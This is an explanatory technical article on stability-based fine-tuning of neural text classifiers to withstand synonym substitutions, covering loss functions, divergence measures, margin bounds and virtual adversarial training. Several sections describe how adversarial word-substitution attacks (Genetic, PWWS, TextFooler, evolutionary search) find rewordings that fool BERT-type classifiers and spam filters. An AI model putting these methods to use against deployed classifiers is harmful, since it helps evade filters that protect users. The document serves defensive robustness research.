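# Stability-based fine-tuning against word substitutions

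## Text classifiers and word substitutions

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, favourable or unfavourable film reviews, or one of four news topics. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. They do well on ordinary text, but many of them give a different answer when someone replaces a few words with near-synonyms. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) describe a network that correctly classed a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classed it as positive when "found" was changed to "discovered". Stability-based fine-tuning trains classifiers so that this happens less often. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective, based on how much the predicted probabilities change when the input changes slightly.

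### From words to probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to map each word or word fragment to a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Words with related meanings tend to have nearby vectors, but the vectors still differ, so swapping in even a perfect synonym changes the network's input.

Further layers then combine the vectors. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that most of the experiments below use, the vector for each word comes to depend on the words around it. "Bank" next to "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" next to "investments". A final layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

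p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to all of them cancels out. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example with six logits: 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. Softmax gives the fifth class a probability of 0.74 and none of the others more than 0.10. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

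Later sections will reuse the following invented example. A two-class classifier gives a favourable film review logits of 2.2 for positive and 0 for negative. Softmax turns these into the probabilities (0.90, 0.10). Replacing one word with a synonym, say "film" with "movie", changes the logits to 0.4 and 0 and the probabilities to (0.60, 0.40). The prediction is still positive and correct, but the positive class has lost most of its lead, and a second swap with the same effect on the logits would make the prediction negative.

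### Fine-tuning and cross-entropy

People now usually build a text classifier by fine-tuning a pre-trained model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled examples of the task. *Masked Language Models*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, describes the usual method for BERT. A special marker goes in front of the text, and the final vector at that position represents the whole text. A small new layer, the classifier head, multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights to get the logits. Fine-tuning learns the head's weights and can also adjust those of the pre-trained model, often only in the last few layers.

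Classifiers are nearly always trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss. For a single text with a known label, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. If that probability is 1, the loss is 0, and as the probability approaches 0, the loss grows without limit. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review that their classifier rates as 0.70 positive and 0.30 negative. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. In the running example, the loss is 0.11 before the swap and 0.51 after it.

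Ordinary fine-tuning never computes that second number. It adjusts the weights step by step to lower the clean loss, which is the average cross-entropy over the training texts in their original wording (clean text). The clean loss doesn't include the network's predictions for slightly reworded versions of those texts, so it can be close to zero even when those predictions vary widely.

### Which words may replace which

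Whether a classifier withstands rewording depends on what rewording one allows, so the field starts from an explicit list. In the formulation of Jia and colleagues, every word in a text has a substitution set: the words that may stand in its place, including the word itself. Choosing one member from each set gives an altered text, and all possible choices together give the full set of allowed texts. Write x for the clean text, y for its true label, f for the classifier and B(x) for the set of allowed texts. The classifier is robust at x if

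f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x)

Since B(x) includes x, the definition requires the classifier to predict correctly on the clean text and keep that prediction for every other text in B(x). A classifier that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a review is consistent but not robust in this sense. *S-GBT* (2026), a recent method for proving robustness, uses essentially the same definition.

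The substitution sets themselves come from a thesaurus or from word vectors, according to a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. Plain word vectors are a risky source. They reflect the company that words keep, and "fast" and "slow" keep much the same company. Most researchers therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which an extra processing step has adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, took up to eight nearest neighbours of a word in such a space, then used a language model to drop the ones that fit the sentence badly. Jia and colleagues kept most of this recipe but tied each substitution set to the original word. Without that rule, an attacker could replace a word, then replace the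 replacement, and drift away from the meaning in small steps. (Whether even a single step always keeps the meaning is open to doubt.)

Giving the same vector to all words that can replace one another would make a network immune to swaps, but it can also merge words with opposite meanings, because synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues linked every word in a vocabulary of 50,000 to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 words ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, tested such grouping on IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews with positive or negative labels. The grouped classifier scored 71.3% with or without an attack, while networks with ordinary training scored 87 to 89% on the clean reviews.

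### Too many texts to check

In principle, one could establish robustness by running the classifier on every allowed text. The number of such texts is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets, so it grows exponentially with the length of the text. Ten words with six options each give about 60 million versions. For IMDB, Dong and colleagues report an average of 6¹⁰⁸ combinations per review, or roughly 10⁸⁴, while Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. An average and a median can differ greatly when review lengths vary this much. Checking even 10³¹ texts at a billion per second would take about 300 trillion years.

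The count is manageable only under a strict limit on how many words may change. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that for any fixed limit the work grows polynomially with the length of the text, rather than exponentially. For example, a review of 215 words, about the IMDB average, with five alternatives for each word, has 1,075 variants with one word changed and 575,125 with two, which are few enough to check. With five words changed, there are about 11 trillion.

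### How attacks search

An attacker needs only one altered text that fools the classifier, and a guided search often finds one quickly. The Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly recombines and alters them, favouring those that come closest to a wrong prediction. PWWS (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*) greedily replaces words with synonyms, in an order that depends on how much each word matters to the prediction and how far replacing it shifts the class probability. TextFooler (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019, *Is BERT Really Robust?*) ranks words by how much removing them changes the prediction, and replaces the most influential ones first.

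These searches greatly reduce the accuracy of classifiers with ordinary training. TextFooler cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing only 6.1% of the words on average. Dong and colleagues found that the Genetic attack reduced another BERT's accuracy from 92.2% to 16.4%. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues, a network rated a scathing review as negative with 78.0% confidence, but after a handful of changes, such as "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters", it rated the review as positive with 59.8% confidence. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 such altered reviews, however, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.

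Random word substitutions fool a classifier far less often than substitutions chosen by a search for ones that do. Yang and colleagues could fool BERT on almost 90% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of the reviews, random substitutions left the prediction correct with a probability above 0.9. The harmful combinations are thus a small share of the allowed texts, and a test with random rewording will mostly miss them. Such a test may be enough for someone concerned only with natural variation in how people write, but it is not enough for a spam filter, because spammers have a reason to search for the harmful combinations.

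Researchers have since used similar synonym attacks beyond classifiers, against models that rank search results, as *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Papers in this field report up to three accuracy figures for the same classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that the classifier gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right after a named attack has searched for harmful substitutions. Certified accuracy is the share for which it has been proven that no allowed substitution makes the prediction wrong.

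The most useful figure would be a fourth one, the share of test texts at which the classifier is robust in the sense defined above. Nobody can compute it directly for long texts, because that would mean checking every text in B(x). Accuracy under attack can overstate this share but never understate it. A successful attack finds a text that the classifier gets wrong, which proves that the classifier is not robust at the original text, but a failed attack may have missed such a text.

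Results from Dong and colleagues show that testing with a single attack can overstate a model's robustness. An ordinarily trained convolutional network (an older, simpler design than BERT) kept 11.3% accuracy under PWWS and 7.0% under the Genetic attack. PWWS had more substitutes to choose from, because a language model filtered them only for the Genetic attack. Every altered text that the Genetic attack found was therefore also available to PWWS. The true accuracy on the larger set of texts is at most 7.0%, but testing with PWWS alone would have given 11.3%.

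Newer searches keep lowering classifiers' accuracy under attack. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports a classifier whose accuracy fell from 76.8% on clean text to 27.6% under an earlier attack called BAE, and to 5.8% under the paper's own evolutionary search. Some of the difference between the attacks probably comes from looser rules, since the evolutionary search changed nearly twice as many words and had no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning. The two figures therefore refer to slightly different sets of allowed texts, and an accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used and what rules it followed.

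Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true figure, because the proof methods can fail for a text on which the classifier is in fact robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true figure lies between the two. Jia and colleagues report both for convolutional networks on IMDB. One network, which they trained specifically to be provable, had 75.0% accuracy under the Genetic attack and 74.2% certified accuracy, so its true figure is known to within a point. Another, which they trained on extra copies of the reviews with random substitutions, had 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy, so its true figure could lie almost anywhere in that range.

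A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) reports that an ordinary BERT with 91% clean accuracy on IMDB fell to 20.1% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, and it presents a modified BERT classifier with a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Apart from a small statistical error, no attack that keeps to the paper's table of synonyms can push that classifier's accuracy below 87.35% on the same test reviews.

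All of these figures count predictions as right or wrong and ignore how close each prediction was to changing. Suppose the swap from "film" to "movie" in the running example is the most damaging change the substitution sets allow. The review then counts as correct both on clean text and under any attack, and the fall from 0.90 to 0.60 does not affect the score.

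## Measuring how far predicted probabilities move

The fall from 0.90 to 0.60 in the film review example does not affect accuracy, but a training method that aims to prevent such falls has to measure them. Here, p denotes the predicted probabilities on the clean text and q denotes those on the perturbed text. In the example, p = (0.90, 0.10) and q = (0.60, 0.40).

### Distances between two predictions

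The simplest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

In the example, this gives ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. The result is the amount of probability that has moved between classes, so it never exceeds 1. Some papers leave out the half. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012) uses the same name for the full sum, which would be 0.60 here, so it is worth checking a paper's definition before borrowing a formula from it.

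Stability terms more often use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares probabilities by their ratio rather than their difference:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

This is the forward KL when the clean prediction comes first. For the example, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. The sum is never negative, though single terms can be, and it is zero only if the two predictions are identical. Swapping p and q gives the reverse KL, 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311.

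The symmetrised KL combines both directions. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019), a method for fine-tuning language models, adds them, which gives about 0.54. Averaging them gives 0.27, so a stability weight tuned for the sum has to be doubled to have the same effect.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also symmetric. It compares both predictions with their midpoint, here (0.75, 0.25), and averages the two KL divergences from the predictions to that midpoint. The result is 0.063. The Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, even for completely opposed predictions, whereas KL has no upper limit.

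One can also compare the logits directly, by summing their squared differences. In the example, the logits go from (2.2, 0) to (0.4, 0), so the squared distance is 1.8² = 3.24. However, adding 3 to both logits gives a squared distance of 18 without changing any probability. Centring each set of logits first, by subtracting its average, fixes this and reduces the example's distance to 1.62. Even centred logits can move a lot while the probabilities hardly change. When the probabilities go from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.999, 0.001), the centred squared distance is 2.67, more than in the example, although the total variation is only 0.009 and the prediction has become more secure.

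*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses the cross-entropy between the two predictions, −Σ p_k ln q_k, as the stability term for image classifiers. This equals the forward KL plus the entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the clean prediction is. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.226 + 0.325 = 0.551. If training treats p as fixed, the entropy is constant and doesn't affect the weight updates. Otherwise, the entropy term also pushes the network to be confident on clean text.

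### What the direction of KL changes

The forward KL weights each class by its clean probability, and the reverse KL by its perturbed probability. This matters most when one of the predictions is nearly certain. Suppose a word swap changes the prediction from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.50, 0.50). The second class becomes 500 times as probable. The forward KL weights this change by only 0.001 and comes to 0.69, while the reverse KL weights it by 0.50 and comes to 2.76. If the swap instead changes the prediction from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.999, 0.001), the forward KL is 2.76 and the reverse KL is 0.69.

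The forward KL is largest when the classifier assigns almost no probability on the perturbed text to a class that had substantial probability on the clean text. The reverse KL is largest when a class with almost no probability on the clean text gains substantial probability on the perturbed text. Successful attacks on confident, correct predictions cause this second kind of shift, which is a reason to include the reverse KL. However, the reverse KL grows without limit as the clean prediction approaches certainty, so a few texts can dominate the average. The forward KL instead approaches −ln q₁, where q₁ is the perturbed probability of the class that the classifier chose on the clean text. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the perturbed text, with the classifier's clean prediction in place of the true label.

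### When a shift is too small to change the label

Whether a given shift can change the predicted label depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest predicted probabilities. For the clean review, the margin is 0.80.

Suppose the total variation between p and q is δ. Probabilities always add up to 1, so what some classes lose, others gain, and both amounts equal δ. No single class can gain or lose more than that. At worst, the leading class loses δ and its closest rival gains δ, which narrows the gap by 2δ. If m is the clean margin, the label therefore cannot change as long as

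TV(p, q) < m / 2

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) prove this condition in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, which studies how technical settings, such as the number format, alter a classifier's output for the same text. In the film review example, the shift of 0.30 is below the limit of 0.40, so the label can't change. A shift above the limit doesn't always change the label, because the probability may move towards the leading class or from one losing class to another.

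Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, extends the condition to KL:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q) / 2)

If the KL is below m²/2, the right-hand side is below m/2, and so is the total variation. For a margin of 0.80, the limit on the KL is 0.32. Total variation is the same in both directions, so the test can use either KL. In the example, both are below the limit, though the reverse KL is only slightly below it, at 0.311.

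Since no margin exceeds 1, this limit on KL is never above 0.5. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous at a KL of 2, where it only bounds total variation by 1, and lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), as a much sharper alternative at KL values of 2 or more. That inequality does not help with labels, since at a margin of 0.80 it would lower the limit on KL from 0.32 to 0.17.

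A better limit comes from using the top two probabilities themselves, rather than just the gap between them. Li and colleagues prove how large the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that has KL as a limiting case, must be before two distributions can have different top classes. Taking their result to that limit shows that the label cannot change if

KL(q ‖ p) < −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest clean probabilities. For 0.90 and 0.10 this is 0.511, well above Pinsker's 0.32. With two classes it is also the best possible limit, because the reverse KL is exactly 0.511 when the perturbed prediction is a tie. The forward KL to the same tie is only 0.368, so this limit is valid for the reverse direction alone.

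### Two hard cases

The margin condition implies that the size of a shift alone doesn't determine whether the label changes. Two invented cases show how badly the two can come apart:

| Clean → perturbed | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation | Half the margin | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) → (0.60, 0.40) | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.063 | 0.30 | 0.40 | stays |
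| (0.52, 0.48) → (0.48, 0.52) | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.02 | changes |
| (0.99, 0.01) → (0.60, 0.40) | 0.459 | 1.175 | 0.143 | 0.39 | 0.49 | stays |

In the second row, the classifier was close to undecided, so a tiny shift changed its answer. In the third row, the forward KL is more than 140 times as large, yet the label stays the same, and the margin condition guarantees that no shift of that size could change it. Using another distance doesn't solve the problem, because the second row has the smallest shift and the third the largest under all of them. A test set can therefore have a low average KL and many changed labels if the margins are small.

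This is why stability and robustness need separate names. Stability describes how little the probabilities move, and one can measure it without knowing the true label. Correctness concerns a single text and its label, while robustness, as Jia and colleagues define it, requires the correct label on every allowed text. The third row is robust but not very stable, assuming that the first class is correct and that no allowed text lowers its probability further. A classifier that gives every text the same probabilities is perfectly stable but useless. Kasa and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem by dropping the 22 of their 180 classifiers whose accuracy was too close to random guessing.

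By the margin condition, the classifier is robust at x if its clean prediction is correct and the total variation stays below half the margin for every text in B(x). Both requirements are essential, and the bound must hold for every text because an average over a few random rewordings gives little information about the worst one.

*Re-Thinking Model Robustness from Stability* (Zhang, Huang and Xu, 2022) defines robustness for image classifiers by how much the loss, rather than the whole prediction, varies in a small neighbourhood of the input. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so with three or more classes it can stay the same when the predicted label changes. Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the prediction goes from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.40, 0.10, 0.50). The loss is 0.92 both times, but the classifier now picks the third class. The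 total variation between the two predictions is 0.25, so it does reflect the change.

### Small logit changes and local smoothness

The KL divergence has a simple approximation when the logits change only a little. Write Δ_k for the change in the logit of class k. Substituting the softmax formula into the forward KL gives, with no approximation,

KL(p ‖ q) = ln(Σ p_k exp(Δ_k)) − Σ p_k Δ_k

Expanding the first part for small Δ produces the average logit change, which the second part cancels, and then half the variance of the logit changes:

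KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ [Σ p_k Δ_k² − (Σ p_k Δ_k)²]

The averages weight each class by its clean probability. In matrix notation, the right-hand side is ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the expansion in this form.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to ½ p₁(1 − p₁)d², where d is the change in the gap between the two logits. When p₁ starts at 0.90 and d is 0.2, the formula gives a KL of 0.0018, and the actual KL is 0.0019. For the swap in the running example, where d is 1.8, the formula gives 0.146, but the actual KL is 0.226, so the formula is only a rough guide for changes of that size.

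The factor p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50, 0.09 at 0.90 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A logit change of the same size therefore produces about 25 times as much KL at 0.50 as at 0.99. This is reasonable, since a small change can flip a prediction near 0.50. A drawback of the factor d² is that a network can lower its KL by shrinking all its logits and becoming less confident.

The expansion also connects a stability term to local smoothness. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input, and it is locally Lipschitz if this holds near a given point. Suppose the logits have this property near a clean text, and a perturbation moves the word vectors by a distance r. The logits then move by at most Lr. The variance of the logit changes can be at most half the square of that distance, so the approximate KL is at most

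L²r² / 4

Hoeffding's lemma shows that this bound holds exactly, even for large changes. Halving the perturbation cuts the bound to a quarter. Combining the bound with Pinsker's inequality and the margin condition shows that the label cannot change while r is below √2 m/L. For a margin of 0.80 and an L of 2, that distance is 0.57. A larger margin or a smoother network extends the safe distance.

*Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) derives a similar bound, also starting from the fact that the margin changes by at most twice the total variation. For a small input change of size ε, the margin changes by at most about ε times the square root of another Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of the network's features changes with the input. Averaging over inputs then gives an upper limit on the share of inputs whose margin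 changes by more than a chosen amount.

Jiang and colleagues also interpret their penalty this way, as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity with the symmetrised KL as the distance between outputs. The restriction to local changes is serious, because their experiments allow each number in a word vector to change by at most 0.00001, and replacing a word with a synonym normally moves its vector much further. Smoothness at the smaller scale may well carry over to actual swaps, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

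The same caution applies to limits on logits. Kasa and colleagues show that a label is safe if the gap between the top two logits is more than twice the largest change in any logit. In the running example, the gap is 2.2 and twice the largest change is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, so the test fails even though the label stays the same. Their sharper version replaces twice the largest change with the difference between the highest and lowest logit changes. That difference is 0 − (−1.8) = 1.8, which is less than 2.2, so the label passes.

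### Other quantities that go by the name of stability

Some researchers measure stability by how far a network's hidden vectors move. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) masks one word of a text at a time and records the cosine distance between the text's average final-layer vector before and after. Across three datasets, three attacks and two models, this distance was about 1.9 times as large for texts that had fooled the classifier as for ordinary texts. The ratio was 1.88 even when the masked words were chosen at random. This makes the measure useful for detecting attacks. Some training methods, such as layer-wise noise regularisation, also penalise changes in hidden vectors directly.

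Hidden vectors and predictions can differ in how stable they are. With a two-class linear head, the probabilities depend on the final vector only through one weighted sum of its entries. If the vector has 768 entries, as in the smaller version of BERT, it can move in 767 independent directions without changing the probabilities. But a short move in the one remaining direction can flip the label if the head's weights are large.

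In work on fine-tuning, "stability" often means that training runs with different random seeds give similar results. This compares several models on the same texts, whereas output stability compares one model's predictions on two versions of a text. SMART has a penalty for each kind of comparison. The first applies to perturbed inputs, and the second applies the same symmetrised KL to the predictions of successive versions of the model on an unchanged text, so that no training step alters the model too much. A low value of the second penalty doesn't show that predictions are stable under synonym swaps. Similar results across seeds don't show this either, since ten runs could all reach 91% clean accuracy and fail on the same swaps.

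Flip rates count changed labels but don't measure how far the probabilities moved. Kasa and colleagues found large shifts that flip rates miss. When numbers were stored in a less precise format, changing only the batch size (the number of texts processed together) moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points, while label changes occurred mostly in predictions with small margins. In another comparison, two changes to the computing setup flipped the same share of labels for one type of classifier, but one moved the raw scores several times as far on average. Much of that movement was in confident predictions.

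Yang and colleagues use a measure closer to robustness, the share of allowed texts that the classifier still labels correctly. A share of 1 means the classifier is robust over that set. Random sampling estimates the share well, and the sample size needed doesn't grow with the length of the text. By their formula, 738 random versions are enough to estimate the share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

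*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) measures how often each word in a classifier's vocabulary can flip a prediction. A word's single-word flip capability, κ, is the share of correctly classified sentences whose predicted label can be changed by replacing one of their words with that word. The classifier's robustness to single-word changes, ρ, is 1 minus the average κ over the vocabulary.

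They computed both exactly for BERT on AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, and on a set of short film reviews. This took 197 and 115 hours, respectively, on a graphics processor. On AG News, 95% of the words could each flip at least 6.5% of the sentences, and on the reviews at least 12.4%. The most effective 0.1% of words could flip up to 38.7% of the sentences on AG News and 49.4% on the reviews. The values of ρ were 90.9% and 83.8%, but an attack that changed a single word still succeeded on 82.7% of the news articles and 93.5% of the reviews. Attacks can succeed this often despite a high ρ because ρ averages over all words, and an attacker needs only one that works.

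Unlike the attack, κ and ρ include replacements that make a sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning. If "terrible" replaces "wonderful" in a film review and the predicted label changes, that counts against the classifier, even though the new label may be correct.

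## Adding a stability term to fine-tuning

Stability-based fine-tuning keeps the clean loss and adds a distance between two predictions to it:

total loss = clean loss + λ · D(p, q)

As before, p is the prediction on the clean text and q is the prediction on a perturbed version of it. D is the distance between them, usually a KL divergence. The stability weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalises a shift in the probabilities relative to a poor prediction on clean text. Training minimises the average of this sum over the training texts.

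In the running example, the clean loss is 0.11 and the forward KL is 0.23. With a λ of 1, the total is 0.33, and about two thirds of it comes from the stability term. With a λ of 6, the total is 1.46.

Only the clean loss depends on the true label, and this loss keeps the network from becoming stable but useless. A classifier that gives every text the probabilities (0.50, 0.50) has a stability term of zero, but its clean loss is 0.69 on every text.

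### One training step

Fine-tuning repeats the following step many times, each time on a small batch of texts:

1. The network processes the clean texts, which gives p and the clean loss.
2. The training program perturbs each text, either by swapping words or by adding small numbers to the word vectors.
3. The network processes the perturbed texts with the same weights, which gives q.
4. The program computes D(p, q), multiplies it by λ and adds the clean loss.
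5. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the total, which describes how the total would change with each weight. The optimiser then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

In the fifth stage, training moves the logits against the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which are (1, 0) for a positive review. The positive logit of the clean review therefore gets an upward push of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. For the stability term, which is the forward KL with p held constant, the gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is q − p. The positive logit of the reworded review therefore gets an upward push of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, three times as large. Because the same weights produce both sets of logits, the actual update is a compromise between these pushes and those from the rest of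 the batch.

### Whether the clean prediction moves too

The clean prediction also depends on the weights, so the stability term can shrink because q moves towards p or because p moves towards q. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021), which is about training robust classifiers more efficiently, uses the chain rule to split the gradient into two parts, one that treats p as a constant and changes only q, and one that does the reverse. Programmers can remove either part by "detaching" a prediction, which makes the software treat it as a constant.

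The choice changes the push on the positive logit, as the table shows for the running example with a λ of 1. A plus sign means that training raises the logit. The negative logit always gets an equal push in the other direction.

| Part of the loss | Push on clean text | Push on perturbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | +0.10 | 0 |
| Forward KL, p constant | 0 | +0.30 |
| Forward KL, nothing constant | −0.16 | +0.30 |
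| Cross-entropy between p and q, nothing constant | +0.04 | +0.30 |
| Symmetrised KL, nothing constant | −0.46 | +0.73 |
| Symmetrised KL, target constant in each half | −0.30 | +0.30 |

If neither prediction is held constant, the forward KL pushes the clean logit down by 0.16, which outweighs the clean loss's upward push of 0.10, so the classifier becomes less confident in a correct answer. In this example, that happens at any λ above about 0.6. Both versions of the symmetrised KL pull the clean prediction down harder. Lowering the clean prediction makes the two predictions more alike but reduces the margin on clean text. Holding the clean prediction p constant removes the direct pull, although changes to the shared weights can still move p.

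Virtual adversarial training, an early method of this kind, holds p constant. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) uses the model's current prediction on the clean text in place of the true label, hence the word "virtual". The method therefore also works on unlabeled text.

Microsoft's code for fine-tuning DeBERTa, one of its language models, follows the last row of the table. It adds the cross-entropies in both directions, holding the target prediction constant in each. In the PyTorch forum thread *Why detach probs in symmetric_kl function (deberta shift)*, Sohaib asked why this was necessary, and K. Frank replied that, for a fixed q, the cross-entropy −Σ p_k ln q_k is lowest when p puts all its probability on the class that q rates highest. A target that could change during training would therefore drift towards certainty rather than agreement with q, and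 the +0.04 in the table is a small example of this. The KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because for a fixed q it is lowest when p equals q.

The Microsoft version gives two identical predictions of (0.90, 0.10) a value of 0.65 rather than 0, because the sum still includes the entropy of both. A high loss during training can therefore mean that the predictions are uncertain rather than unstable.

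A perturbation chosen by a search also depends on the weights. Miyato and colleagues ignore this dependence in virtual adversarial training because its gradient takes a lot of computation and adds noise to the updates.

### What the extra passes cost

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With a random perturbation, the stability term adds another of each, which roughly doubles the computation. Holding p constant saves little computation on labelled text, because the clean loss requires a backward pass through the clean prediction anyway.

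Searching for a damaging perturbation takes more computation, because each search step needs another forward and backward pass to compute how the divergence changes with the input. With K search steps, virtual adversarial training needs K + 2 backward passes: K for the search, one for the stability term and one for the clean loss. Training with a single search step therefore takes at most about three times as much computation as usual.

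TRADES, a 2019 method for image classifiers, adds a forward KL term to the clean loss. It normally searches for ten steps, which makes twelve backward passes by the same count. *SORA* (2026) still includes TRADES in its comparison, with a stability weight of 6. Its formula for TRADES writes the weight as 1/λ, so a larger λ means a weaker stability term.

Zheng, Song and colleagues avoided most of the extra computation for image networks. They first trained on the clean loss alone, then added the stability term only for fine-tuning, when they updated only the final layers. In their experiments, this worked as well as training the whole network with the term from the start.

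### Stability training for images

That work, *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016), concerned accidental changes to images rather than attacks. Compressing, resizing or cropping an image can alter a network's output even when a person can barely see the difference. In one example, a network gave "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, although the two frames looked the same.

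They perturbed the images by adding random noise to every pixel. Adding the noisy images to the training set with their true labels made the network worse at its original task. On a test of ranking similar images, the score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with moderate noise and 5,065 with stronger noise. They therefore computed the ordinary loss only on clean images and used the noisy copies only in the stability term. With that method, the score on clean images rose slightly, to 7,368.

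For classification, they tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on the original images was 77.9% with the stability term and 77.8% without it. On heavily compressed JPEG copies, it was 67.9% with the term and 61.1% without. The network had trained on random noise rather than JPEG compression, so some of the stability carried over to another kind of change. But nobody chose the compressed images to fool the network, so this test is closer to random rewording than to a word substitution attack.

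Zheng and colleagues call their distance for classification a KL divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. As the table above shows, the difference matters only if the clean prediction isn't held fixed.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues had proposed a similar penalty the year before in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), using a targeted perturbation instead of random noise. Their training penalises how far a small change to the input can move the prediction, measured in KL divergence.

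Finding the most damaging small change takes an extra trick. The KL divergence is zero when the perturbation is zero, and it can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction to search in. Miyato and colleagues get round this by starting from a tiny random perturbation. Near the clean input, the divergence caused by a perturbation r is approximately

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL with respect to the input. The most damaging direction is the one that H stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. Multiplying a random vector by H again and again, and rescaling it each time, gradually turns it towards that direction. This is called the power method. The program never has to compute H itself, because the gradient at a tiny displacement d is approximately Hd, which takes one backward pass. Finally, the program scales the result to a chosen length.

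Miyato and colleagues were surprised that a single multiplication was enough for good results. With two classes, the expansion in the previous section explains why. The KL is then approximately ½ p₁(1 − p₁) times the squared change in the gap between the logits. If g is the gradient of that gap with respect to the input, then

H = p₁(1 − p₁) ggᵀ

Multiplying any vector by this matrix gives a multiple of g, so one multiplication finds the worst direction exactly, unless the random start is perpendicular to g. The multiple can be positive or negative, so about half the time the perturbation makes the classifier more confident in its prediction. An attacker would always choose the direction that makes it less confident. For very small perturbations, both directions give the same KL, so the stability term penalizes them equally.

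A random perturbation of the same length has much less effect, because it mostly points in directions that barely change the model's output. The average IMDB review in one of the text experiments below has 239 words, each represented by a vector of 256 numbers, or about 61,000 numbers. In the two-class approximation, random noise on average causes about 1/61,000 of the KL that the worst perturbation of the same length causes.

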